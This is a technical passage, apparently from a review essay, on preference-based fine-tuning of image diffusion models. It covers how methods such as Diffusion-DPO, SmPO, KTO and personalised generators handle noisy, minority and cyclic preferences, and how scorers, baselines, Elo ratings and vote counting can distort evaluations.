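In the paper's tests on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts, the method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an ImageReward score of 0.43, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL, the scores were 0.95 and 0.87. With 30% of the labels reversed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still reached 0.31. Relabelling each pair by a majority vote of four scorers and the original human choice gave 0.32 and took slightly longer overall.

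These results are better evidence about handling errors than about handling differences in taste. Someone with an unusual taste makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, unlike random reversals, which have no pattern. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels may be distributed differently. The evaluation also didn't ask the people whose choices had been given less weight. It used scorers trained on pooled human judgments, which are likely to give high scores to a model that ignores uncommon preferences.

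When preferences are cyclic, the labels that contradict a model's ranking may come mostly from majorities. In the running example, the standard loss ranks the images C, B, A. The contradicting labels are the 60 votes for A over B, the 60 for B over C and the 20 for A over C, and 120 of these 140 belong to majorities. If training halved their weight, B would lead A by 40 to 30, C would lead B by 40 to 30, and C would lead A by 80 to 10. The weighted data would then have no cycle and would support the ranking C, B, A, which none of the viewers holds.

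### Softer labels

A milder approach keeps every label but takes account of how close the decision was. Otherwise, a 51 to 49 vote is treated the same as a unanimous one. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Diffusion-DPO. Almost every pair in Pick-a-Pic has only one vote, so the paper's method, SmPO-Diffusion, uses PickScore to estimate what other people would have chosen.

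PickScore scores both images, and the higher-scoring one becomes the winner regardless of the human label. Dividing the difference between the scores by the full range of scores in the dataset gives $d$, and $q = \sigma(d)$ is the estimated probability that the winner is preferred. The loss multiplies the Diffusion-DPO margin by $10(2q-1)$.

| Score gap, as a share of the range | Estimated preference for the winner | Multiplier |
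|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.6 |

Diffusion-DPO applies a multiplier of 1 to every pair. In SmPO-Diffusion, a pair with equal scores does not affect training, so the method effectively drops the closest pairs and emphasises the clearest ones.

This differs somewhat from a usual soft label. If 60% of viewers prefer one image, a usual soft label trains the model until it predicts 60%. The multiplier changes how strongly the loss pushes the two images' scores apart, but for a single pair the loss keeps pushing without limit, as in Diffusion-DPO.

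The estimated probability also does not measure disagreement. Two images that split the public into opposing camps can have equal PickScores, as can two images nobody cares about, and neither pair would then influence training. Relying on PickScore also removes any cycle, as with Diffusion LAIR.

Real vote shares would not preserve the cycle either. An ordinary soft label of 60% affects the loss in the same way as 60 labels for one image and 40 for the other, so with unlimited data it produces the same Borda order as before. With the running example's vote shares, the multiplier of Lu and colleagues is 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 6 for C over A. The best fit still ranks the images C, B, A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that generates the three images equally often, the ideal policy generates C 72% of the time, B 21% and A 6%, compared with 93% for C under the standard loss.

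On the HPSv2 test prompts, SmPO-Diffusion raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's median ImageReward score to 0.885, compared with 0.195 for Diffusion-DPO, and needed a fifth of the computing time. But most of the gain over Diffusion-DPO is unrelated to varied preferences. Lu and colleagues also replaced the random noise in Diffusion-DPO with an estimate of the noisy images the model would have passed through to generate each picture, and that change alone raised the score to 0.778. Smoothing accounts for the rest, which is about 16% of the gain on ImageReward and between 7% and 29% on the other four scorers.

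### Likes and dislikes instead of pairs

Diffusion-KTO, which Shufan Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from judgments of individual images as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. These judgments are easier to collect because a user only has to react to one picture. Diffusion-KTO adapts KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method for language models that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues had published earlier that year and named after the psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

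KTO compares an image's score $s$ with a reference point $z$. The score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and $z$ is the average of this quantity over the policy's own outputs. A liked image contributes a value of $\sigma(s-z)$ and a disliked one $\sigma(z-s)$, and training maximises the average value. If a share $q$ of the judgments of an image are likes, and likes and dislikes have equal weight, the image's average value is

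$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,\sigma(s-z)$$

Training therefore promotes an image that people favour in more than half of their judgments and suppresses one that they favour in fewer than half. Because the logistic function flattens at both ends, a judgment that strongly contradicts the model has little influence, whereas in direct preference optimisation it has the most influence.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a result about contradictory preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, and a share $q$ of people, more than half, prefer output 1 to output 2. If likes and dislikes have equal weight, the optimal KTO policy always produces the majority's choice. The optimal policy under direct preference optimisation is more likely to produce the minority's choice whenever

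$$q^{1/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(1) < (1-q)^{1/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(2)$$

that is, whenever the reference model favours the minority's output strongly enough. With a 60 to 40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model would have to make that output at least 58 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$, just over 1.5 times as often would be enough.

The theorem guarantees that KTO follows the majority, which is not always an advantage. If voters split 60/40 between two outputs, KTO would never produce the one the minority prefers. Direct preference optimisation, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both outputs equal probability, would produce them 60% and 40% of the time.

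The theorem also covers only two outputs, so it doesn't apply to cycles. In the running example, counting each win as a like and each loss as a dislike gives C 60% likes, B 50% and A 40%, the same as their Borda scores. With the reference point held fixed, as it is during each update, the best policy produces only C for any value of $\beta$.

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.706 when trained with Diffusion-KTO, 0.195 with Diffusion-DPO, and 0.738 with plain training on preferred images. Diffusion-KTO and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are both now dated.

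### A generator that knows who is asking

The other approach is to condition the model on the viewer. A preference that looks like noise in pooled data can then be useful information about one person.

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents a method of this kind, called PPD, which needs only four preference pairs per user. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, processes the four prompts with their preferred and rejected images, and PPD uses the model's internal representation as a description of the user. New attention layers feed this description into the image generator. Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, but only the policy, not the reference model, receives the description of the user who made each choice. The original generator's weights stay frozen, and a new user requires no further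 training.

To see whether one model could serve several tastes, Dang and colleagues first created three artificial users, each following a different scorer. The shared model's images beat those from ordinary Diffusion-DPO 56% of the time on CLIP, 87% on aesthetics and 79.5% on HPS. Separate models trained for each scorer did better than the shared model. Blending two users' descriptions produced images between their tastes.

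For real users, Dang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few examples of each person's choices and asked it to predict which image that person would prefer. Its predictions matched users' actual choices 83% of the time, after the researchers discarded pairs where its answer changed with the order of the images. By this measure, PPD beat untuned Stable Cascade 78% of the time for users absent from training and 81% overall (the abstract gives 76%). Part of that lead may come from general improvement rather than personalization, since ordinary preference training would also beat an untuned model.

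*Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) separates personal from general improvement more carefully. Its method, PAT, starts with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, palette and mood, and compresses them into 50 dimensions. A shared network scores every image on each dimension, and a user's overall score for an image is a weighted sum of those 50 scores. Only the weights differ between users, and PAT fits them to each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry model. To generate an image, PAT leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the image's score for that user.

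PAT predicted 77.1% of held-out choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points at every level of data, even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. This is evidence against treating all minority labels as noise, because a person's earlier choices would not help predict later ones if uncommon choices were only errors. Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers could help Adaptive-DPO distinguish minority tastes from errors, since errors generally don't recur in a person's choices the way tastes do.

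The same figures also support a shared model. Guessing would be right half the time, so shared weights provide about 20 of the 27 percentage points by which PAT improves on chance. The accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because winning images in Pick-a-Pic recur in later comparisons. Unless the split keeps whole sessions together, the same image can appear in both training and test pairs.

The gain in generated images was smaller. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's past choices, picked PAT's images over those of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons. The figure was 58.5% for a reproduction of PPD and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt. Four general scorers scored PAT's images higher only 45% to 52% of the time, so its advantage seems to come from matching individual users' tastes. As with PPD, the users themselves did not judge the new images.

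Other recent work mostly looks for better descriptions of users. *PIPE* (2026) represents each person as a weighted mixture of a few basic user types. Its images beat the original SDXL's 66.2% of the time and PPD's 63.2% of the time. *Premier* (2026) learns a description of each user during training and lets it affect each word of the prompt differently. It argues that large multimodal models miss fine distinctions when a user's history is long. *PrefGen* (2025) separates signals that identify a user from signals about what the user likes. For example, someone who always asks for cars is easy to recognise, but that doesn't reveal which pictures of cars they prefer. This distinction matters for PPD, whose user descriptions allowed a classifier to place the right person among its top 16 guesses out of 300 in 90% of cases.

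### How much must it know about each person?

Most users record few choices. Dang and colleagues had to exclude 824 Pick-a-Pic users who had made too few to supply four examples. The PAT experiment needed at least 61 choices from each person, including 50 for testing, and its 631 users are about a seventh of those in the original training set. For people with little history, PAT adds a small personal adjustment to weights shared by the whole population, so a new user starts with the aggregate taste.

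A rough idea of the viewer's taste can be enough, though. Suppose a generator places each viewer of the running example in the right group 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two groups at random. On average, 60 viewers get their first choice and 20 get their last. Showing everyone C gives 40 their first choice and also gives 20 their last. Below 60% accuracy, the personalised generator gives more viewers their last choice than showing everyone C does.

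The groups don't have to be precise either. Two rankings alone can't produce a cycle, so the generator can combine two of the three groups.

| What viewers see | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for everyone | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B for those who rank A or B first, C for the rest | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Each viewer's own favourite | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Two well-chosen questions would identify any viewer's group. Viewers who prefer A to C belong to the group that ranks A first, and a choice between B and C separates the others. Real tastes are less tidy, but the example shows why the choice of questions matters. PPD uses four random pairs from a user's history, and Dang and colleagues suggest choosing more informative pairs in future.

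*Personalize at Test Time* warns that a user's history and learned preferences may reveal sensitive information, and that personalised images may reinforce the user's biases.

### When one person's choices are cyclic

Personalisation removes cycles that come from disagreement between people, but not cycles within one person's preferences, like those of the 17 students in May's experiment. PPD and PAT both rely on the Bradley-Terry model within each person, so they cannot represent such a cycle, just as the standard loss cannot represent a group's.

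PAT fails to predict 23% of held-out choices, but nobody knows how many of these failures come from cycles. Momentary errors, changes of mood and features missing from its 50 dimensions would also cause failures. If a person's criterion depends on what the image is for, a developer could make the purpose another input, but that would not help if the criterion changes with the pair of images being compared.

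Showing several images and letting the viewer choose is less demanding because it requires no personal data. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* analyses this approach for language models, measuring how often a random user will find at least one of $k$ outputs as good as the single output of any rival policy. The best rate any method can guarantee in general is $k/(k+1)$, which is one-half for a single output, two-thirds for two and four-fifths for four. In the running example, offering B and C together beats the two-thirds guarantee. Only the 20 viewers who rank A first would prefer a rival's A to both, and they would still get their second choice.

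The extra outputs help only if they differ. The paper proves that drawing several outputs from an equilibrium policy may barely raise the guarantee above one-half, since a policy that always shows the majority's favourite repeats the same output. The standard loss has a similar problem in the running example. Its ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ shows C 93% of the time, so two draws would both be C in about 86% of cases.

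The guarantee assumes that each person has a ranking or follows a Plackett-Luce model. Someone with truly cyclic preferences may have no stable favourite among three images, but seeing them together lets the viewer pick one for that occasion, and the generator doesn't have to predict which.

### When everyone sees the same image

A poster, a book cover or an illustration in a public building can't change with each passer-by. A generator also needs a default style for people it has no information about, even if it is personalised. Dang and colleagues randomly blanked out the user description during training so that PPD could also work without one. On those training steps, the loss pools everyone's choices, as in ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

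For such uses, the case for a single aggregate taste is strong. The Borda rule favours images that few viewers rank low, which suits a picture that people can't avoid seeing. The rule is less suitable for a default that users can easily change, where a distinctive image may do little harm by displeasing some of them.

Even with a good aggregation rule, the data may represent the wrong people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population. The standard loss gives every label the same weight, so a Pick-a-Pic user who made 1,000 choices has 100 times the influence of one who made 10. Giving each user equal total weight would correct that imbalance but still leave out people who will see a public image and never used the app.

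## How could one tell whether a method represents group taste better?

Most of the evidence for the methods in earlier sections comes from scorers or from win rates against a single baseline. Both place images or models on one scale from worse to better, so they can't be used to show whether a method handles cyclic taste. Human votes don't have to be reduced to one scale, but the result depends on which pairs people see and how the study counts their votes.

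### What scorers leave out

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on different collections of human judgments, but by the same method. Training converted the scores of two images into a predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other, and adjusted the network to match the recorded choices. This is again the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each image a single score for a given prompt, so the scorers' rankings never contain a cycle.

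Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, describe the usual way to compute win rates from scores. Two models each make an image for the same prompt, and the image with the higher score wins, however small the difference. A model's win rate is the share of prompts it wins.

In the running example, a scorer fitted to all the votes ranks the images C, B, A. Judged by its scores, a model that always produces C beats one that always produces B on every prompt, although 60% of viewers prefer B. The always-C model also beats the equilibrium policy (20% A, 60% B, 20% C) 90% of the time, if identical images count as half a win each, although real viewers would split evenly between the two. A method that found the equilibrium exactly would therefore score poorly.

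### Training and testing with the same scorers

Several methods also use the same scorers to label training images and to judge the results. The clearest case is Diff.-NPO, for which Hu and colleagues use the same five scorers for both.

Suppose a score is the sum of an image's real appeal and an unrelated error, with equal variance. When the program picks the highest-scoring of eight images, half of that image's expected lead over the average score is error. If the error comes from a visible feature, such as strong colours, the policy learns to produce that feature because it raises the score. Averaging five scorers reduces this problem only if their errors differ. Four of these five build on CLIP's image features, so some of their errors are probably shared.

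*SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making Diffusion-DPO more stable, reports two figures that show how much selecting images by scorers can raise their scores. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an ImageReward score of 0.17 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. A second test generates five images per prompt and keeps the one with the best average over four scorers, including ImageReward. The same untuned model scores 0.82 in that test, more than any tuned model in the first. The selected images may well be better than typical ones, but these scores can't show by how much because the same scorers selected the images.

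Shared scorers don't guarantee good results, however. Hu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly on the images their five scorers ranked highest, and the resulting model beat the original only 51% of the time on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. They attribute this to the low quality of images made in 10 denoising steps.

Overlap between the scorers used for training and testing matters less when both methods share it. Online Diffusion-DPO and Diff.-NPO learned from the same scorers, so the overlap gave neither an exclusive advantage, although the method that fits the labels more closely may still benefit more from their errors. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diff.-NPO's lead over SePPO, which learned from different labels, comes almost entirely from CLIP and ImageReward, while SePPO is slightly ahead on PickScore.

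Testing with a scorer that played no part in training would catch some of these errors. It would still give each image one number.

### The choice of baseline

Win rates against a fixed baseline can mislead even when people do the judging. Suppose three models always produce A, B and C respectively, and the 100 viewers compare the models using one of the three as the baseline.

| Baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C | Resulting order |
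|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 80% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 20% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

When each of the three models serves as the baseline in turn, each comes first once and last once. Using a fixed baseline means the other two models are never compared with each other, so the result depends on the choice of baseline, just as the standard loss depends on which pair is missing.

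Most papers use the untuned generator as the baseline. Li and colleagues also compare their method, DMPO, directly with each of its competitors, and in one case the ranking reverses. On the HPSv2 test prompts, with ImageReward as the judge, plain training on preferred images beats untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 81.50% of the time, while DMPO beats it 79.75% of the time. But when the two methods are compared directly, DMPO wins 53.50% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 400 prompts, so the gap between the first two results would be only seven prompts, and chance could explain the reversal.

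For SDXL, the aesthetics scorer's results were one prompt short of a full cycle between models. Plain training beat the original model on 61.25% of prompts, the original beat DMPO on 52.25%, and DMPO and plain training each won half. Such a cycle would not prove that taste in images is cyclic, as the earlier example of generators that output numbers showed.

The most detailed study of this problem concerns text. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examined AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The study had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo judge pairs of answers from 20 systems, showing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

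When GPT-4-Turbo judged selected groups of three systems, its preferences were not transitive on 4.0% of instructions if the weakest system was clearly behind the other two, and on 8.5% if all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every group, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. Position bias affected its judgments on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes not transitive even on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause.

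These preferences largely averaged out across instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle between whole systems when the judge saw each pair of outputs in both orders, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama-3-70B, but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus. Only 20% of systems kept the same rank across all 20 possible baselines. Some of these rank changes come from near-ties. Also, win rates averaged over varied instructions can deviate from the Bradley-Terry formula even if the win rates for each instruction follow it.

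To remedy this, they compare every system with every other in a round robin, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. With both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. To save computation, they also propose a tournament that matches a new system mainly with others of similar strength, which needs about $\log_2 M$ comparisons instead of $M$ for a leaderboard of $M$ systems.

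A round robin removes dependence on one baseline, but the final fit still puts the systems in a single order. Xu and colleagues consider this adequate because they found so few cycles, and they suggest models with several dimensions for future work. If three systems always produced A, B and C respectively, the fit would rank them C, B, A by average win rate.

### Average results and worst results

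Round-robin results can be summarized in ways other than averaging. Hu and colleagues define the duality gap, which measures how far a policy is from an equilibrium. Without the penalty for straying from the reference model, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest possible opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds one-half. A policy that always shows A has a gap of 0.6, because C beats it 80% of the time. The gap is 0.2 for a policy that always shows B or always shows C, and zero for the equilibrium.

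The method with the best average result may not have the best worst-case result. The table compares the ideal policy of the standard loss at $\beta = 0.1$ with the equilibrium policy.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (C 93% of the time) | 77% | 41% | 50% | 56% | 41% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ranking methods by their average win rate across opponents is the Borda rule applied to models, so it tends to favour methods that follow the Borda score. Ranking them by their lowest win rate against any single opponent favours methods that seek an equilibrium. For a fair comparison, researchers would publish the full table of win rates and state in advance which summary they will use. They can't test a real generator against every possible opponent, but its worst result against a varied set of rivals gives a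 lower bound on how far its win rate can fall below 50%.

### From votes to leaderboard ratings

On public leaderboards for image generators, visitors typically see two images for the same prompt, made by unnamed generators, and vote for one. The site then turns the votes into one rating per generator, usually with a Bradley-Terry fit or the closely related Elo system from chess.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, analyse what happens to such ratings when the results don't fit a single scale. After a contest between players $a$ and $b$, the Elo system changes the rating of $a$ by

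$$\eta\,\big(S - \sigma(r_a - r_b)\big)$$

where $S$ is 1 if $a$ won and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Player $b$'s rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. Hamilton and colleagues prove that, for fixed win probabilities and a fixed, connected schedule of matches, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. These are also the ratings that a Bradley-Terry fit to the same matches would give.

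They also prove that if the win probabilities don't fit a single scale, the final ratings depend on how often each pair is compared, as the scores in preference training do. With the three single-image models and equal numbers of votes on each pair, C finishes 94 points above A on the usual Elo scale. If only 10% of votes are between C and A and the other two pairs get 45% each, A finishes 32 points above C. The order reverses once fewer than one vote in seven is between C and A.

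Leaderboards may match similar generators more often or give new ones extra votes, which changes the schedule. If a site adjusts the schedule based on the current ratings, the ratings may never settle. Hamilton and colleagues cite an earlier report of this behaviour and argue that their theorem explains it.

They also propose a statistic for measuring how far results depart from a single scale. A leaderboard could publish it alongside its ratings. It is unclear whether anyone has checked a current image leaderboard for cycles. The analysis of TigerLab votes described earlier found none among the image generators it selected, but it covered only one collection of older models. Outsiders cannot check for cycles on a site that publishes only ratings, because they would need the number of wins for every pair.

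### How human studies count votes

Papers on new training methods sometimes include their own human studies, which are usually small. Li and colleagues took 100 prompts and paired DMPO's image for each one with images from five other versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two or three people judged each of the 500 pairs on overall preference, visual appeal and fit to the prompt. Every comparison involves DMPO, which is in effect a fixed baseline, so no three models are all compared with one another and the results can't contain a cycle. With 100 prompts per pair of models, a win rate near one-half has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

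Yang and colleagues used more judges per pair to evaluate SIPO. They recruited 12 annotators, six men and six women aged 21 to 25, and divided them into three groups of four. Each group judged the same 200 pairs without knowing which model had made which output. A majority vote within each group produced a verdict or a tie, and a majority of the three group verdicts determined the final result.

Two rounds of majority voting can misrepresent the 12 votes. If the groups split 3–1, 3–1 and 0–4, each output has six votes, but the first wins two groups to one. If they split 4–0, 2–2 and 2–2, the first output leads eight votes to four, but the result is a tie. If the votes are grouped at random, a 6–6 split produces a winner about 10% of the time, and an 8–4 split produces a tie about 22% of the time. These errors don't favour either model, but they add noise that a simple count of votes would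 avoid.

Majority voting also exaggerates differences, as it did in the 2023 Diffusion-DPO study. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of preferring one model's output, this procedure gives that model a win rate of about 69%, counting ties as half. An 80% chance becomes about 96%. In the running example, the three wins in the cycle would become 69%, 69% and 96%. Their total of more than 230 exceeds the limit of 200 for viewers with consistent rankings, so a reader might wrongly conclude that some individuals choose in circles.

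Twelve people of similar age and education are also a narrow sample of public taste. SIPO's main text describes the study as a ranking of videos from four models, so the study provides no human evidence about SIPO's image models. Any rankings the annotators gave would hide cycles in each person's own preferences, as in the image collections discussed earlier.

### An experiment that could settle the question

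A useful experiment would measure taste before any generator is trained. Researchers could draw 60 prompts at random and make five images for each, which gives 10 pairs and 10 triples per prompt. About 200 viewers, recruited to match the public that the generator will serve, would each judge all the pairs, with the order of the pairs and the position of the images randomized. On a quarter of the prompts, viewers would judge every pair again a few days later. This comes to 750 choices per viewer and 150,000 in all. At the RankDPO paper's estimate of five cents per comparison, the choices would cost $7,500, excluding recruitment.

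The repeated choices would separate slips from stable preferences. Suppose people change their answer on 18% of repeated pairs. If every choice is equally likely to be a slip, the slip rate is 10%. Someone with a firm ranking of three images would then choose in a circle about 9% of the time, but in the same circle on both occasions only 0.7% of the time. A clearly higher rate of repeated circles would be evidence of cycles within individual taste. A real analysis should estimate the slip rate separately for each pair, because people slip more often when images are close.

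One of two tests for the group checks whether a single score can fit the votes. It adds up the score gaps around each triple, which would sum to zero if a single score fit. In the running example the sum is 2.20, with a standard error of about 0.70 if 30 different viewers judge each pair, so even a modest study would detect the misfit.

The other test checks for an actual majority cycle, and needs more votes because all three majorities must be clearly above one-half. At the usual 5% level, the test would confirm the cycle in the running example nearly three times in four with 200 viewers, but less than half the time with 100. With 600 triples, up to 30 could pass by chance. Researchers should therefore find the set of win rates without a cycle that best fits the data, simulate the whole study from it many times, and compare the number of apparent cycles in the simulations with the number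 in the real study. The simulations should keep each viewer's choices together, since choices by the same viewer are not independent.

Researchers could then fit three preference models to the votes of 160 viewers: a single score per image, a vector model such as the General Preference Model, and a mixture of viewer types. Each model would predict the choices of the other 40 viewers. In the running example, tossing a coin gives an average log loss of 0.693, the best single score gives 0.675, and the true win rates give 0.615. The single score achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement over a coin toss, so a model that can represent the cycle should be easy to recognise by its lower loss.

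Testing generators would require a larger training set, with all pairs among several images but fewer viewers per prompt. Two preference models would be trained on the same votes. One could represent cycles, and the other would give each image a single score. Each would supply labels for the same online training method, with the same starting generator, the same number of new images and equal effort tuning $\beta$. The two resulting generators would be compared with each other, with one trained by ordinary Diffusion-DPO, and with the untuned generator.

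New viewers would then compare the four generators in a round robin on new prompts. With 400 prompts and five viewers per prompt for each of the six pairings, the study would need 12,000 votes. The researchers would count every vote separately and publish all six win rates. They could also train a challenger to beat each finished generator, which would give a better estimate of the duality gap than using the other three generators alone.

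A separate panel would judge every pair among several images for each test prompt, to identify the prompts where a single score per image fits the votes poorly. If the advantage comes from representing cycles, the generator trained with a judge that can represent them should do better against challengers on those prompts than the one trained with a single-score judge, and about as well on the rest. An equal advantage on all prompts would suggest another cause, such as a more accurate judge.
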